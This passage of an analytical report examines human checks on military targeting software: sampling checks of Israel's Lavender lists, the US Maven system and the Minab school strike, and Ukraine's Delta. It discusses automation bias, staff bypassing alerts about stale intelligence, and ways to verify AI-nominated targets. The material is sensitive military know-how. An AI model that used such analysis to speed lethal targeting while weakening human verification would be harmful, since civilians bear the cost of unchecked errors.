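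| Treatment of officers who insisted on checking more | Superiors allowed it, but few officers tried | Superiors rebuked them or gave the file to someone else |
| Length of reviews after mass strikes on junior suspects ended | Reviews stayed short out of habit | Reviews grew longer once the rules changed |

Records of rejected nominations would also help. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes send back targets that software proposes, according to Elliott. He gives no rate, and the IDF may not have kept all the data needed to calculate one. After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, reported that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected.

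## What does a sample-based accuracy check say about any one target?

According to the officers who spoke to Abraham, intelligence staff measured Lavender's accuracy before the Israeli army approved its lists for general use. The staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom the software had selected, and concluded that it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time. If the checkers can recognise a wrong name, a check like this can show roughly how many names on a list are wrong, but not which of the unchecked names are wrong. The figure also goes out of date when the list changes.

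The only accounts of the check come from one group of six officers, and Abraham does not say whether any of them did the checking. Ynetnews relays a matching account from the Guardian, but the Guardian relied on the same officers. The IDF did not mention a sample in its reply to the Guardian. Outsiders therefore do not know how many names staff checked, what evidence they used or how they counted doubtful cases.

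### From a few hundred names to 37,000

Suppose staff checked a random sample of 400 names and found 360 correct, a share *p* of 0.9. Another random sample of 400 would probably have given a slightly different share. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. For a sample of *n* names, the 95 per cent interval is usually approximated as *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is 0.9 ± 0.03, so the accuracy of the whole list is probably between 87 and 93 per cent.

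Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. If the sample was typical of them, about 2,600 to 4,800 were wrongly marked. The table shows how the estimate changes with the size of the sample, assuming that 90 per cent of the names in each sample are correct.

| Names checked | Likely accuracy of the list | Likely errors among 37,000 | Errors found in the sample | Errors left among unchecked names |
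|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84 to 96% | 1,500 to 5,900 | 10 | about 3,690 |
| 400 | 87 to 93% | 2,600 to 4,800 | 40 | about 3,660 |
| 1,600 | 88.5 to 91.5% | 3,200 to 4,200 | 160 | about 3,540 |

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the error rate but barely reduces the number of people wrongly listed. If staff checked 400 names and found 40 wrong, they could remove those 40, but any unchecked name would still have about a one in ten chance of being wrong.

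The sample also included only people Lavender had listed, so it could not show how many militants the software missed. If an armed group has 40,000 members and the software nominates 20,000 people, 18,000 of them correctly, the list is 90 per cent accurate but omits 22,000 members, more than half. Staff could estimate that number only by checking people who scored below the threshold. Missed militants matter for civilians too, because a commander who thinks many remain has a reason to lower the threshold.

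The list's error rate also differs from the average civilian's risk of being wrongly marked. If 3,700 people were wrongly marked, that was about one in 600 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A developer could truthfully say that the software had left more than 99 per cent of civilians off the list, even though one name in ten on it was wrong. The two rates differ because harmless people far outnumbered real targets, as harmless aircraft did in the Patriot case.

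### When the list changes

The threshold is the most obvious thing that can change, and B., the senior officer, said it fell when targets ran short. Suppose staff check a list of 15,000 names and find that it is 90 per cent accurate. Their commander then lowers the threshold, which adds 22,000 names, and only 60 per cent of these are correct. The longer list has 13,500 + 13,200 = 26,700 correct names out of 37,000, so it is 72 per cent accurate. A commander who still relied on the 90 per cent figure would expect 3,700 false nominations, but there would be 10,300.

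These numbers are invented, and the real loss of accuracy could have been much smaller or larger. Nobody has reported what the threshold was when staff drew the actual sample.

The measured accuracy also depends on who counts as a Hamas operative, and B. says the army sometimes broadened that definition. Suppose a sample of 400 contains 360 members of the military wing, 25 police or civil defence workers and 15 people with no connection to Hamas. The same list is 90 per cent accurate under a narrow definition and 96 per cent accurate under a broad one. Abraham's account leaves some doubt about which definition the checkers used. He writes that they tested for "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere that the other 10 per cent were not members of its military wing. Someone can be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to the military wing, so if the checkers used the looser test, fewer than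 90 per cent of those listed may have been fighters.

A target's name can be correct but linked to the wrong phone. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) likewise concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza depended on faulty data and inexact approximations. If 90 per cent of the names were correct and staff had the right phone for 90 per cent of those, only 81 per cent of nominations would lead to the intended person. Even a correct name and phone would not guarantee that he was there when the bomb fell. Abraham's sources said that the army sometimes struck a home at night when the target was somewhere else, because officers had not checked in real time.

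Software can also fail on data from conditions it was not trained on. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an extreme case described by Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general. An experimental program had been trained to recognise a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When engineers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but still reported 90 per cent confidence. Recognising missiles in images is a different task from ranking people by their phone records. But Gaza's residents also changed their behaviour abruptly, as families fled and stopped using their phones in the usual ways, so a model trained on peacetime data could well have become less accurate.

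RUSI saw no sign that the IDF was correcting its models during the war, and warned that software without such feedback repeats its errors and may get worse. It also cites Abraham's report that the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. If that is right, the army gave up the most direct way of checking whether the 90 per cent figure still held.

### What the checkers could see

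A sample-based check includes only the errors that its checkers detect. If the true share of false nominations is *e*, and checkers detect a fraction *d* of them without rejecting any correct names, they will report an error rate of *d* × *e*. Checkers who detect half of the false nominations will therefore report 10 per cent when the true rate is 20 per cent, or 7,400 people on a list of 37,000. They might also reject some correct names, which would make the software look worse.

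Checkers' ability to catch errors depends heavily on having evidence that the software did not use. If they saw only the call records behind Lavender's scores, the 90 per cent figure would partly measure agreement between two readings of the same data. Knowing that the software had selected everyone in the sample might also push checkers towards agreeing with it, as the pathologists' estimates moved towards the AI's.

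American records from the air war against Islamic State suggest that a second look at the same evidence can miss many misidentifications. The New York Times obtained the military's own assessments of civilian casualties, and its reporters visited many of the sites. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) reports that misidentification played a part in 4 per cent of the cases in the military's records but was a major factor in 17 per cent of the incidents at the sites visited. Both figures are shares of strikes that harmed civilians, not error rates for target lists, and the sites were not a random sample. Still, a gap that large fits a 2018 warning by Larry Lewis and a colleague that the military would systematically undercount misidentifications when it had few troops on the ground.

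In one of Khan's cases, a US task force in Syria saw white bags in a walled compound in November 2016 and took them for ammonium nitrate, which can be used in bombs. It struck the compound, believing it was an explosives factory. After online reports that civilians had died, military analysts studied six months of images and concluded that the compound was more likely a cotton gin. A checker who looked only at the original footage of the bags might have marked the nomination correct.

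Errors can also concentrate in particular groups, such as the police and civil defence workers whom Lavender reportedly flagged, and an overall average does not show this. Suppose a sample of 400 people includes 32 police or civil defence workers, only eight of whom are lawful targets, and 352 of the other 368 people are correctly listed. Overall accuracy is still 360 out of 400, or 90 per cent, but the list is 25 per cent accurate for police and civil defence workers and 96 per cent accurate for everyone else. An officer who knows that a man is a policeman should therefore not treat 90 per cent as the chance that the nomination is correct.

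A sample can also be most useful here. If the checkers notice that errors are concentrated among police and civil defence workers, staff can individually examine everyone in those groups on the full list, about 3,000 people. That would remove most of the errors for less than a tenth of the work of checking everyone. Staff can treat mistakes "statistically", as one source put it, and still look at where they occur.

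### The case for a known error rate

The officers who defended the 90 per cent accuracy figure had a reasonable argument. People also put the wrong names and buildings on target lists, and militaries rarely measure how often. A list with a known error rate of 10 per cent may be better than a hand-made list whose error rate is unknown and could be 5 or 25 per cent.

The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, shows how badly a list compiled by people can fail, and that repeated individual checks are a weak safeguard if every reviewer reads the same outdated file. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports, citing sources, that people were responsible for the error and that the compound had probably been on a US target list built up over decades. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation,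 reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note did not reach commanders because the analyst's software had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. Senator Tim Kaine, in his *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* (2026), complained that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

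No one seems to know how common such mistakes were, either. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told senators in May 2026 that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used in Iran. The Intercept (2026) reports that the command had cut its civilian harm team from ten people to one, so the single investigation may reflect staffing more than accuracy. CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, said that commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Checking a random sample of those targets against new photographs might have exposed the problem before the war.

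The argument for a known error rate is weaker when the software adds targets that people would never have nominated. Israel's pre-war process covered only a few dozen senior commanders, and an error rate of 20 per cent among 50 people would mean ten mistakes. An error rate of 10 per cent among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 mistakes, most of them among junior suspects whom the old process would have left alone. The lower rate does not make up for a list hundreds of times as long, especially since the alternative to attacking an unverified junior suspect was often no attack at all.

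Another defence was that checking everyone would have taken too long. One intelligence officer told Abraham that you don't want to invest manpower and time in a junior militant. Whether it would have taken too long depends on what a proper check involved. At 20 minutes each, 37,000 names would take about 12,300 hours, or roughly five days for the 300 soldiers in Israel's main target factory if they did nothing else for eight hours a day. At a full working day each, the same soldiers would need about four months. The old process of cross-checking sources was probably closer to the second figure, so skipping it did save a lot of time. But the army could also have chosen to attack fewer people if it couldn't verify all 37,000.

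### How industry uses samples

Factories that produce more items than inspectors can examine use acceptance sampling, in which inspectors check a random sample from each batch and accept or reject the whole batch based on the result. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, the US military first applied the method to bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship because a bullet has to be fired to be tested, whereas checking a target file takes time but leaves the file intact.

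The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) sets strict conditions for sampling, including of data and records. Each batch must consist, as far as practicable, of items of the same type made under essentially the same conditions at the same time. A target list that staff extend by lowering the threshold would not qualify as one batch. The tables allow an acceptable level of at most 10 per cent defective items, which is the error rate reported for Lavender, and a supplier has no right to deliver an item it knows to be defective. If inspectors reject a batch, the supplier must re-examine every item before offering it again.

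The 1963 standard treats dangerous defects differently. It calls a defect critical if it is likely to endanger people who use or depend on the product, and it lets the buyer inspect every item for such defects and reject the batch as soon as one is found. The Department of Defense's specification for munition parts, *MIL-DTL-18714F (OS)*, requires inspection of every part for critical characteristics unless the contract specifies otherwise. These definitions cover people who handle the product and were not written with people on a target list in mind. Still, the military would not normally accept a part on the basis of a sample alone if its failure could kill a soldier.

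A later standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, describes a procedure that would suit a continuously updated list better. Inspectors first examine every item, and may switch to sampling only after a set number in a row have no faults. They return to examining every item if they find one faulty item in a sample or if production conditions change. A list with 90 per cent accuracy would seldom reach the sampling stage. If the rule required 50 correct names in a row, the chance that any given run of 50 met it would be 0.9 to the power of 50, or about one in 200.

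A manufacturer can also recall a bad batch that it discovers after delivery. An army can remove a name from a target list only before the strike, so it needs to discover a bad batch sooner than a manufacturer does.

### A sounder check

Staff could learn much more from the same method by sampling each range of scores separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. The table uses the invented list from above, with 400 people checked in each range, and adds 30,000 people who scored just below the threshold.

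| Range of scores | People | Correct in a sample of 400 | Likely accuracy | Estimated false nominations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 | 360 | 87 to 93% | 1,500 |
| Lower, added later | 22,000 | 240 | 55 to 65% | 8,800 |
| Just below the threshold | 30,000 | 100 | 21 to 29% | None yet, but 22,500 if the threshold fell again |

A commander could see from these figures that the added names account for 85 per cent of the errors, and that lowering the threshold further would add three false nominations for every correct one. The bottom row also gives a partial estimate of how many militants the software missed, about 7,500. Staff should separately sample police, civil defence workers and other groups prone to misidentification, because a general sample will contain few of them. In the earlier example, eight correct names out of 32 would put accuracy for that group between about 10 and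 40 per cent.

The checkers should not know which names the software chose. Staff could mix its nominations with names that analysts had proposed and names that nobody had proposed, then ask the checkers to judge each one. This would guard against deference to the software. It would also measure the analysts' own error rate, so commanders could make the comparison with people that the software's defenders invoke. The evidence should include material the software never had, such as a recent photograph, an informer's report or an interview with a prisoner. Some names will have no such evidence, and checkers should count those as unknown, because counting them as correct would inflate the software's measured accuracy when it chose people about whom little is known.

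Repeating the check would show when accuracy had fallen. Suppose staff check 100 new nominations a week and stop using the list if more than 15 are wrong. If true accuracy were 90 per cent, they would stop by mistake in about 4 per cent of weeks. If it fell to 80 per cent, they would have about an 87 per cent chance of noticing in the first week and about a 98 per cent chance of noticing within two weeks, provided they could recognise every error. At an hour per name, this would take 100 hours of work a week, which is little for a unit with hundreds of soldiers.

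Stopping must also affect names already on the list. *MIL-STD-1916* requires inspectors who find a critical fault during sampling to examine everything produced since the last good item. The equivalent here would be to suspend strikes on every name added since the last successful check until an analyst had examined it. Someone other than the commander who wants more targets should apply the rule, or the limit of 15 errors could rise over time, just as the threshold fell. Statistics cannot determine what the limit should be or whether the law permits one.

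### Two men with the same score

Even an excellent sampling scheme cannot establish whether a particular person is a fighter. Two men might both score 87, in a range where careful checks have found 90 per cent accuracy, though one is a fighter and the other is a baker who bought a used phone from a fighter. Nothing in the software's data or the sample distinguishes them. An analyst who opens the baker's file may notice that the contacts and the voice on the phone changed in March. That would lower the chance that he is a fighter from 90 per cent to close to zero, which further sampling could not do.

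Individual verification also produces errors, so individual and sample-based checks work better together. Suppose analysts examine all 37,000 names, catch 70 per cent of the 3,700 false nominations and wrongly reject 5 per cent of the correct ones. They would approve 32,745 people, including 1,110 false nominations, and the list's accuracy would rise from 90 to about 97 per cent. Only a blind sample of the approved names could establish whether the analysts were doing that well.

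## What did people check when the United States used Maven?

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting software. It gathers intelligence into one display, proposes targets and suggests weapons for them. American forces relied on it in 2026 when they struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. Officials say that people made every final decision. On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the school in Minab, which a military database still listed as part of a naval base. The failure began with the people who wrote the listing, but Maven may have made it easier to attack the building without checking it again.

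### From drone video to target lists

Project Maven began in 2017 as a way to search drone video. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that a Pentagon team used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to identify places in the Middle East where militants might be hiding. Palantir later turned the project into the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications in a single picture of the battlefield.

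Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems. With Maven, he said, an officer can identify a target, get a plan for striking it and act on the plan in one system. The software works out which unit is best placed to attack, from what direction and with what munitions. Stanley was speaking at a Palantir conference, so he was unlikely to dwell on the system's weaknesses.

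Claude, Anthropic's language model, became part of Maven in late 2024. Accounts of its role differ. Semafor reports that Claude scans and summarises documents, and that language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. Klare writes that the combined system can list targets of a given kind, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* attributes the suggestions, coordinates and ranking to Maven without specifying Claude's part.

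Even the smaller role affects review, because a summary can leave out the one line in a file that casts doubt on a target. A reviewer who reads only the summary will not know the line exists.

The Pentagon has since been replacing Claude because Anthropic would not allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. In September 2026 the department was about to move all its classified AI work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The new models may make different mistakes from Claude's.

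Public figures on Maven's accuracy are few and old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures measure how well it recognised objects in images. They do not measure the accuracy of Maven's list of nominated targets in Iran, where many targets were fixed sites that people had identified years earlier. They do suggest that analysts who check Maven's detections have many errors to correct.

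### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence that Maven saves staff and time comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that adopted it early. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Georgetown University researcher Emelia Probasco found that roughly 20 people using Maven performed about as well as the unit that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That unit had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The corps also cut the time it needed to target accurately by a factor of 100.

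Descriptions of Maven by officials and reporters suggest which tasks the software took over and which it only sped up. The table describes the system during the Iran war, after Claude was added.

| Task | What Maven changed | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Searching images | Software marks possible objects | Confirm or reject them |
| Reading reports | A language model summarises them | Decide whether to open the originals |
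| Moving data between systems | One system replaces eight or nine | Very little |
| Choosing a unit and a weapon | Software proposes options | Select one |
| Legal review and approval | Information arrives in minutes instead of hours or days | Lawyers advise and a commander decides |
| Assessing the damage | Software evaluates the strike and updates the target list | Decide whether to strike again |

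Moving data between systems seems to be the only task that has nearly disappeared. People still do the others, but more often start from something the software has prepared. Some of the lost work was probably useless as a check, since a clerk copying coordinates between screens is more likely to introduce an error than to find one. But some of it made people read the underlying reports, as with the Afghan kill list.

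Probasco's comparison concerns speed and staffing. A small staff that can propose as many targets as a large one cannot check as many. If 1,000 nominations arrived and each needed 20 minutes of independent checking, the work would take ten minutes per person for a staff of 2,000 and almost 17 hours per person for a staff of 20. Most of the 2,000 were not there to check targets, so the real loss of checking capacity was smaller, but the commander of a 20-person team would still need to bring in more analysts or accept less checking.

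### The first days of the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post reported that US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, so the rate fell to about 290 a day after the first 12 days. The targets included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence sites and 1,450 industrial sites.

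Officials say people approved these targets through the usual process. A former senior defence official told the Post that the approving commander usually has three stars, though a sensitive target can go to someone more senior. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days.

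Officials have not published how long reviewers spent on each target. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting by Katrina Manson of Bloomberg that senior commanders received in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Both she and Cooper were describing how fast information arrives. A commander could use the time saved to think longer about each target or to strike more targets. The number of targets in Iran suggests that much of that time went into striking more.

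Time pressure varied between targets, however. Former military leaders told Semafor that staff choose fixed sites well in advance, military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. That last review would have been feasible for the first day's targets. If there were 1,000 targets and each took 20 minutes, 21 analysts working eight hours a day could have finished in two days.

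It is less clear whether Central Command had enough qualified people. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed its analysts, and the military was sending more analysts to vet targets after the war began. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting was a dying career field because the military had spent two decades on counterterrorism. He said that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

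The office that oversees the Pentagon's responsible use of AI was also short of staff, with three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, the month the war began (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Such an office would normally set and monitor rules, not review individual targets, so its vacancies are unlikely to explain any particular mistake.

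### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports that both were still intact when a satellite photographed them at 10.23 on the morning of 28 February. Children were in class when the strike came, at about 10.45 according to the provincial governor, roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began.

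Accounts of the next few minutes conflict. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles. After the first, the head teacher reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents, and the second hit that room. Abdollah Karyanipak, who had two sons at the school, told the Post that the school had asked parents to collect their children, so he was already waiting at the front door when the first missile hit at about 11.20. He said two more blasts followed five or ten seconds later. Both his sons died. A local media organisation with government ties was present when he spoke.

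The interval between the missiles matters for human review because, if minutes passed, someone watching might have seen children and called off the rest of the attack. If only seconds passed, the remaining missiles were already on their way and nobody could have reconsidered.

President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran, but video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile, which Iran does not have, hitting a building near the school. On 19 May, Cooper acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*), and it found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

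Estimates of the death toll range from about 156 to 182:

- In March, Iranian state media put it at 175 or more, according to the Post.
- WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* used a lower figure, as did Just Security.
- In July, state media gave a total of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
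- Minab's prosecutor later gave a final count of 156, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child.
- Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to Shalev.

The last two counts are the most detailed and are nearly equal, so the true number is probably close to them. The prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school.

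### How the listing survived

The school building had once belonged to the naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated its walls in blue and pink. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. A December 2025 image examined by Amnesty International shows people in front of the building. The school was also online, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

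The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies intelligence to the US armed forces, keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A Post source who knew the process was unsure which agency was responsible for the school, but said it was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff. The Post's sources also disagreed about what planners thought they were attacking. One said the building was on the list as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot in the same area. Just Security, drawing on The New York Times, reports that the database labelled the school as part of the base.

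An analyst noted the change in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's audit office warned in 2020 of long-standing deficiencies. The analyst did the kind of check that substantive review requires, but the note had no effect on the people who approved the target.

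Old images alone do not explain why the staff who reviewed the building left its entry unchanged. They may have been looking at images that The New York Times reported were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, but the fence and separate entrances were already there by then. To catch the mistake, reviewers would probably have needed to compare the images with earlier ones, or to ask what the building was for instead of whether it was still standing. Semafor similarly argues that reviewers who did not compare images from different years had little reason to doubt the listing.

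Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested target vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. But three people who know the process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting because of the operation's speed and scale.

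Three anonymous sources told CNN that officials bypassed repeated automatic warnings about outdated intelligence out of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike, The New Arab reports. Central Command did not answer The New Arab's questions. If the sources are right, someone with the power to delay the strike was warned that the file was old. That would be a different failure from the analyst's lost note, because better links between databases would not have prevented it.

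Just Security points out that legal review based on the same entry would not have exposed the error either. The final look in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike was another chance to catch it. A reviewer who noticed something odd would normally have asked for computer vision to compare satellite images for changes, but Semafor's sources did not know whether anyone had.

### Where the investigation stands

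The military seems to have understood the basic error quickly. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school site, and one of CNN's sources said officials knew "within days" how the mistake had happened. By 11 March, The New York Times had reported a preliminary finding that US forces were responsible and had used outdated data.

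The full inquiry took much longer. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official attributed the delay after that to the need to examine failures that went back years. But CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. The official's explanation is not very convincing, because it is hard to trace a mistake through years of intelligence without that review.

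In June, senators sought to withhold travel money from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, until the Pentagon released the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Lawmakers repeated the demand in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would be withheld until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. According to Crust News, a small outlet that relayed the story, the report had been almost finished for months. It reportedly blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date images and "an overreliance on AI". Democrats won control of Congress in those elections and have promised to investigate Hegseth's handling of the Pentagon, according to CNA's *Hegseth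 vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026).

### Did software contribute?

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". Semafor's sources, including former military officials, agreed. Semafor added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare more satellite images than people can, and that even an internet search would have found the school.

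Part of this view is well supported. The listing was older than Project Maven, and a former senior defence official told the Post they would be surprised if the Minab site had not already been on a target list. The military has also made the same kind of mistake without such software. In 1999 US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map.

A different AI system could have found the school. Maven was in use when the war began, but nobody has reported that it flagged the building as a school. It probably drew on the old database entry and, if so, would have repeated the error and added a precise location and a priority. Just Security warns that software can give an old label "a false aura of analytical confidence" in this way.

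Critics focus more on pace. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" when people rely on the machine's output. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that the military did not take all feasible precautions. Kahn and colleagues regard decision-support software as key to how the United States attacked thousands of targets so quickly. Without it, planners might have had to choose fewer targets for the first day, and might not have included a building in a provincial town.

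The timing of the strike complicates this argument. The missiles hit Minab within hours of the start of the war, before reviewers could have fallen behind on new nominations. Planners had prepared the opening strikes in advance, and the Israeli military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. Any pressure from volume must therefore have come during the planning. That is possible, since planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and the reports of bypassed alerts suggest that someone was rushing. But the Post's sources did not know whether the school was one of the late additions.

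How much the software is to blame could depend on how and when the school became a target. Maven's speed explains little if planners chose the school years earlier and kept it on the list, but much more if Maven proposed or promoted it in the final weeks, among hundreds of others. The military's records should show when the school was added to the first day's targets, whether a person or the software proposed it, and how long the last reviewer had the file open.

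The reported finding of overreliance on AI weakens the claim that software had nothing to do with the strike. Investigators had records that most of the people quoted in March probably had not seen. But "overreliance" could mean that staff trusted Maven's ranking, read a summary instead of the file, or assumed that the software had already checked for changes. The finding also comes from news accounts of an unpublished report, so it is weaker evidence than the report itself would be.

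In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492*, AI is classified as the main cause of the harm at Minab, which is more than the cited evidence supports. Software that sorts incidents for this public register made the classification. The entry links to only two news reports, and one of them is a Guardian essay whose headline suggests that AI had been wrongly blamed.

### An old entry as a recommendation

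Whatever Maven contributed, reviewers of the Minab file deferred to a label that other people had written. An entry in an official database influences a reviewer much as a machine's recommendation does. It looks settled, it usually omits its author's doubts, and such entries have generally been reliable before. Reviewers apparently saw a naval building in the file, much as the Patriot crews in 2003 saw a symbol for a missile. Each review that left the entry unchanged may have made the next reviewer more confident in it.

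Striking more targets makes such errors more likely to kill people, even when the target list is very accurate. Suppose one entry in 500 is as badly out of date as the one for the school. A commander who strikes 50 targets will probably hit none of these outdated entries, and careful staff might check all 50 anyway. A commander who strikes 13,000 should expect to hit about 26 of them, unless reviewers find them first. Nobody has published the real error rate for the Iranian target list.

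Some targeting specialists want to use more AI to find outdated entries. Software could, for example, compare every target with Google Maps and send anything suspicious to an analyst. This would take few resources, might well have flagged the school, and would be a more independent check than another reading of the same file. But it would produce more alerts, and if CNN's sources are right, officials had already bypassed existing ones.

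A stricter rule would keep any target off the strike list until someone had confirmed its current use from a recent image or another fresh source. A commander could then strike only as many targets as staff could verify. The existing alerts could have had the same effect if switching them off had required someone outside the strike's chain of command.

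## What human checks remain in the Russia–Ukraine war's targeting software?

A Ukrainian drone crew usually watches its target on live video until moments before the strike, so it has the fresh evidence that reviewers of the Minab school's file lacked. Software now finds many targets and passes them to units that can attack, but people still decide what each object is and whether to strike it. Their checks seem to work fairly well for vehicles at the front, but are weaker when the target is far away, when civilians live nearby or when jamming cuts the pilot's video. Ukraine also examines video of each claimed hit, though only after the strike, and rewards the unit responsible.

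### From a sighting to a strike

Ukrainian forces have several programs that let a reconnaissance drone's crew mark a target, such as a vehicle, on a shared digital map so that a nearby unit can attack it. Kropyva, which volunteers developed, runs on a tablet and sends a marked position to nearby guns, according to xxtomcooperxx's Substack post *….and now something entirely different…*. GIS Arta also takes in reports from radar, satellites and observers with mobile phones. According to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia*, GIS Arta highlights the artillery batteries within range of a target and takes into account which ammunition suits it.

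Delta is broader than either. According to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026), it combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images, and the armed forces had introduced it at every level by August 2025.

In an account for the Modern War Institute at West Point, James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine, described how Delta works. An operator has about 30 live videos on a screen. When Avengers, a video-recognition platform, flags a probable vehicle in one of them, the operator looks at it, classifies it only as precisely as the picture allows ("car", "howitzer" or "unknown") and publishes it on the map. The commander responsible for that area can then attack it without asking a distant headquarters.

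Each map entry can keep the image, the time and the name of whoever reported it, so a user with doubts can check the evidence or message that person. Reviewers of the Minab file had no such link to the analyst who noticed the change there. Andreasen wants the US Army to adopt Delta and has reason to stress its strengths, but journalists saw a similar process. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes a command post where a red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged his coordinates, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. After the first drone missed, the officer sent the location and the video to two other units.

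### What each check can catch

Kahn and colleagues group Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva as AI decision-support systems, but much of what these programs do, such as sharing a map or listing the guns within range of a point, requires only a database and some geometry. Machine learning matters mainly for recognising objects on video, extracting reports from text, and guiding some drones at the end of their flight.

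| Step | Software | Who checks | What they can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object on video | Machine learning | The operator watching the video | A shadow or a friendly vehicle marked as Russian | A good decoy, or something the software did not mark |
| Adding it to the map | Database | A duty officer, and other crews in the area | Wrong coordinates, or a vehicle that is already disabled | A wrong identification, if everyone relies on the same video |
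| Choosing a weapon | Mostly database and fixed rules | The local commander | Friendly troops nearby, or a poor use of a scarce weapon | A mistake by the crew that identified the target |
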